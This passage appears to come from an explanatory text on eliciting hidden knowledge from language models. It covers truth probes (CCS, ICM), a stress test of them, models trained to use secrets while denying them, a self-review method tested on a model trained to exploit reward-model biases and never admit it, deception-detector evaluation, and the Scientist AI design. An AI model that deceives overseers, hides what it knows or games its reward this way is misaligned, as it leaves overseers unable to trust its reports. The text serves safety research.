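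1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Is the diamond in the vault? Yes".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the main difference within each pair would be which word came last.
4. Train a probe that converts the two results into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, so as to minimise the average over all questions of

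$$\underbrace{\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 50% to everything, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small only when one of the two is close to zero. Probabilities of 90% and 10% have a loss of 0.01, while 50% and 50% have a loss of 0.25. For 90% and 80%, which contradict each other, the loss is 1.13.

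The formula doesn't use the right answers, so a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss. Probabilities of 10% and 90%, for example, give a loss of 0.01 in either order. The two imperfect instruments in the vaults left the same ambiguity. Canavan and colleagues resolved it in their tests by choosing whichever direction scored better, which required the correct answers. Someone without those answers would need another reason to choose one direction over the other.

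The loss is also low for many features other than truth. Suppose every prompt mentions a professor who favours one of the two answers. A probe that detects the professor's opinion can assign a probability of 100% to the favoured answer and 0% to the other, which gives the minimum loss of zero even if the professor is always wrong. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS sometimes finds the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

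### Internal coherence maximization

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for a set of true/false labels that fit together. If $x_i$ is a statement and $y_i$ its label, the method searches for labels with a high value of

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled statements}\big)\;-\;(\text{number of contradictions}).$$

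Here $P$ is the probability the language model gives to a label after reading the others, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the rest. The second term penalises labels that can't all be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum.

The search starts with a few statements labelled at random. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Developers can train the model on the final labels. Canavan and colleagues report that, for small training sets, this worked as well as training on the correct answers.

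But labels can fit together without matching what is true. If a model easily recognises left-wing statements, labelling them all "true" and all right-wing ones "false" would make each label easy to predict from the others. Both CCS and ICM therefore depend on truth being more prominent in the model than any competing feature.

### A stress test

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are. In the usual datasets, truth was the most prominent feature, about half the statements were true, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

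The researchers compared methods that could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy one (which of two numbers is larger), or both. They used the correct answers to the hard task only for scoring. They ran the tests on two versions of the language model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels the examples, then relabels them several times using its own previous labels as a guide. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

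**Features more prominent than truth.** In one task, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers picked one solution at random and made it stand out. When the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

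Another dataset contained political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statements were factually correct, the answers from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. With a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from all but one method matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness.

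**Unbalanced training sets.** People who look for malicious code usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. CCS did at least as well when all the mathematics solutions in its training set were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were correct. The first result is surprising because if every claim in the training set is false, the "Yes" version is always the false one, and subtracting the averages in step 3 should also remove the difference between true and false.

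The task closer to real use was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on the number comparisons didn't depend on the share of safe examples. Its AUC was 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no definite answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and neutral about the opinions. To test this, they measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% for a method that treated both kinds alike and close to 100% for an ideal one. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions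 well, with AUCs above 0.8. A user of such a method couldn't tell from its confidence which questions the model could answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways of combining methods. They trained a probe on the CCS loss and the labelled easy questions together, hoping the easy questions would rule out irrelevant features. They also combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by how often it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy questions. These combinations sometimes helped. For example, only combinations of probes avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. But none worked reliably across the three challenges. Weighting probes by agreement has the same weakness as a majority vote among models, because most of the probes may have found the same wrong feature.

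The study left out methods that retrain the whole model, and its mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial enough that some methods simply separated the two sources. It also didn't include a model that was trying to interfere with the methods, which would presumably make the methods less reliable. The researchers could measure every failure because they had the answers. If someone used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they would have no answers to compare with, and a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

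### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can create a ground truth for hidden knowledge by training a model to have such knowledge. In an early example, Mallen and Belrose (2024) introduced "quirky" language models, which give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probes could often recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when the models' output was wrong.

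In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third gives advice that fits the user's sex while denying that it knows it. In two cases, the secret never appears in the training data, so the model must infer it from examples of the right behaviour.

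The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets. For instance, they asked the third model questions whose correct answer depends on the user's sex. All three models did about as well as ordinary models that had been given the secret in the prompt. A separate language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secrets with help from various elicitation methods, many of which improved its guesses. The most successful in all three settings used only the models' inputs and outputs. Methods that read activations helped consistently, but less.

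The auditor had some advantages. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and the user's sex had only two possible values. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can also leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this for the secret word and the user's sex by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

### Training a model to explain activations

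A probe usually answers one fixed question. More recent approaches, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. An auditor could then ask about something nobody had built a probe for.

Dietz and colleagues put the explainer inside the model it examines. They add a small set of extra parameters, which stay off while the model answers a user. When switched on afterwards, they make the model review its own answer. The extra parameters can't affect the original answer, so developers can make the review as sensitive to possible problems as they like.

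Dietz and colleagues needed examples of correct reviews to train the reviewer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote these after seeing how the model responded both to a neutral prompt and to one designed to cause misbehaviour. The core challenge, they write, is that "we do not know what the model was actually thinking". If a review describes a motive the model didn't have, training on it teaches the reviewer to invent motives. They therefore kept only examples that seemed to show deliberate misbehaviour, but that judgement was still based on the model's visible behaviour.

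They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B deliberately trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for answers that mentioned countries' populations. The model was also trained never to admit this.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the extra parameters | 0% | 100% |
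| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model with the extra parameters | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reviewer's training examples contained none of the invented biases, yet its reviews often named the bias an answer had exploited. A version trained without any topics related to exploiting rewards did about as well.

The result is good evidence that a model can disclose something it learned to conceal, but weaker evidence that the reviewer can report why the model gave a particular answer. The reviewer shares the parameters of the model that learned the biases, so it may be able to tell from the text alone that an answer exploits a bias, as a person who knew the list of biases could.

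Half the answers in this test exploited a bias. If only one in 1,000 did, a reviewer with the same error rates would raise about 50 alarms for every real case, and someone would have to find out which was real. With biases this obscure, no outsider could do that by reading the answers.

As in the introspection experiments, the researchers knew the secret because they had planted it. Finding 96% of planted secrets shows that a method works on secrets of that kind, but knowledge that a model acquires on its own in ordinary training might take a different form, perhaps spread over many parts of the network and unlike anything people have a word for. Success on more planted secrets could make it more plausible that the method would find such knowledge too, but it can't test this directly.

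### Labelling a real lie

Developers would also like a detector that recognises when a model is deliberately deceiving them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that evaluating one properly requires examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which we don't yet have. They consider the proposed workarounds valuable but not enough on their own.

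Lies are harder to label than falsehoods. To call a false statement a lie, we have to know that the system believed something else, and we still lack a rule for what counts as a belief. We also have to know that it meant to mislead and wasn't just playing a role the prompt had given it.

Mistakes in the labels can favour the wrong detector. Suppose researchers collect 100 false statements and label them all as lies, although 20 are honest mistakes. A perfect lie detector would flag 80 and appear to miss a fifth of the lies, while a detector that flags every falsehood would appear perfect. The second detector's score would not measure how it handles a system that misleads people by choosing which true things to say.

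### Scientist AI

Developers could build a system trained only to make honest predictions, instead of trying to extract honest answers from a model trained for other purposes. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is trying to do this with a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal case for it.

Its main part, the *Predictor*, gives a probability for any statement about the world that is either true or false. Training pushes these probabilities toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities you get by updating some initial ones (the *prior*) on all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports this posterior without regard to the effects of its answer. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

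The developers first sort the data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts, while almost everything else counts only as a record that somebody said something. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's claim that its product is safe, which the system records as evidence that the company said so.

Suppose the product initially has a 50% chance of being safe, and the company would call it safe with 95% probability if it were and 80% probability if it weren't. The statement then raises the chance that it is safe only to

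$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.80}\approx 54\%.$$

A model trained to imitate text would learn instead that companies usually call their products safe.

Whenever the data contain a claim, the system must also treat the claim's truth as a possible explanation for why someone made it. This trains the Predictor to estimate facts that nobody recorded. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to be the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many people's statements and measurements. A user could then ask for the probability that the diamond is in the vault, rather than the probability that a guard would say it is.

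The design also addresses forecasts that change their own outcomes, such as forecasts of bank failures. Scientist AI trains on data that its developers fix in advance, so the effects of its predictions can't influence its training. It treats publishing a prediction as an action and estimates what would follow. For a sound bank, published forecasts of a 2% and a 99% chance of failure would both come true. The Predictor reports this, and a separate program chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful forecast. The same program withholds any prediction that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

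The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause the specified harm by repeatedly underestimating it. Group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R.$$

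If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. But nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the Predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

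They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors with a common cause are far more likely to occur together. For instance, a Predictor that had learned to say what people would conclude would err wherever people would be fooled, so one cause would produce all of these errors. They argue that $C$ is small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects, but a human simulator could arise without any such reward.

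Scientist AI is still more a design than a system. The 2026 paper states what sorting the data must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers in Montreal were still building the honest AI. LawZero had started in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding.

### Does the impossibility theorem apply to Scientist AI?

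Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. (One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on Scientist AI.) They are right that a lack of goals doesn't exempt a system, because their argument assumes only a system that answers questions and training that scores the answers.

However, their theorem covers only training that is indifferent between all the systems that perform perfectly in it. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero for the Bayesian posterior and higher for anything else, on every question the system can receive. A human simulator would depart from the posterior on some of those questions, so its loss would be higher and the training wouldn't be indifferent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the design as specified, but it would apply to an actual system whose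 training loss didn't meet that requirement.

Meeting it will be hard, because nobody can compute the posterior over so many statements. A practical version could only require that answers fit the data and one another, and two very different systems might meet that requirement equally well. They could differ, for example, over what a sentence means. If the Predictor came to use "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "people would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

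Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to survive translations, paraphrases, measurements and contradictions, which would make it more complicated than the right one. But as the breaker pointed out in the ELK game, imitating a person may be simpler than translating honestly. Bengio and colleagues leave their assumptions about meaning to be tested by experiment, and suggest, for instance, comparing the Predictor's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody has made that claim. Like other consistency checks, this could expose a wrong meaning but couldn't confirm the right one. They also acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, and say that they only partly solve ELK.

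Even a perfect Predictor would give the same answers in two worlds with the same record, so we couldn't use its honesty to tell which world it was in. But its honesty would be a mathematical relation between its answers, its prior and its data. As with differential privacy, an auditor could in principle prove that this relation holds without observing any outcome, though in practice the posterior would take far too much computing power to calculate.
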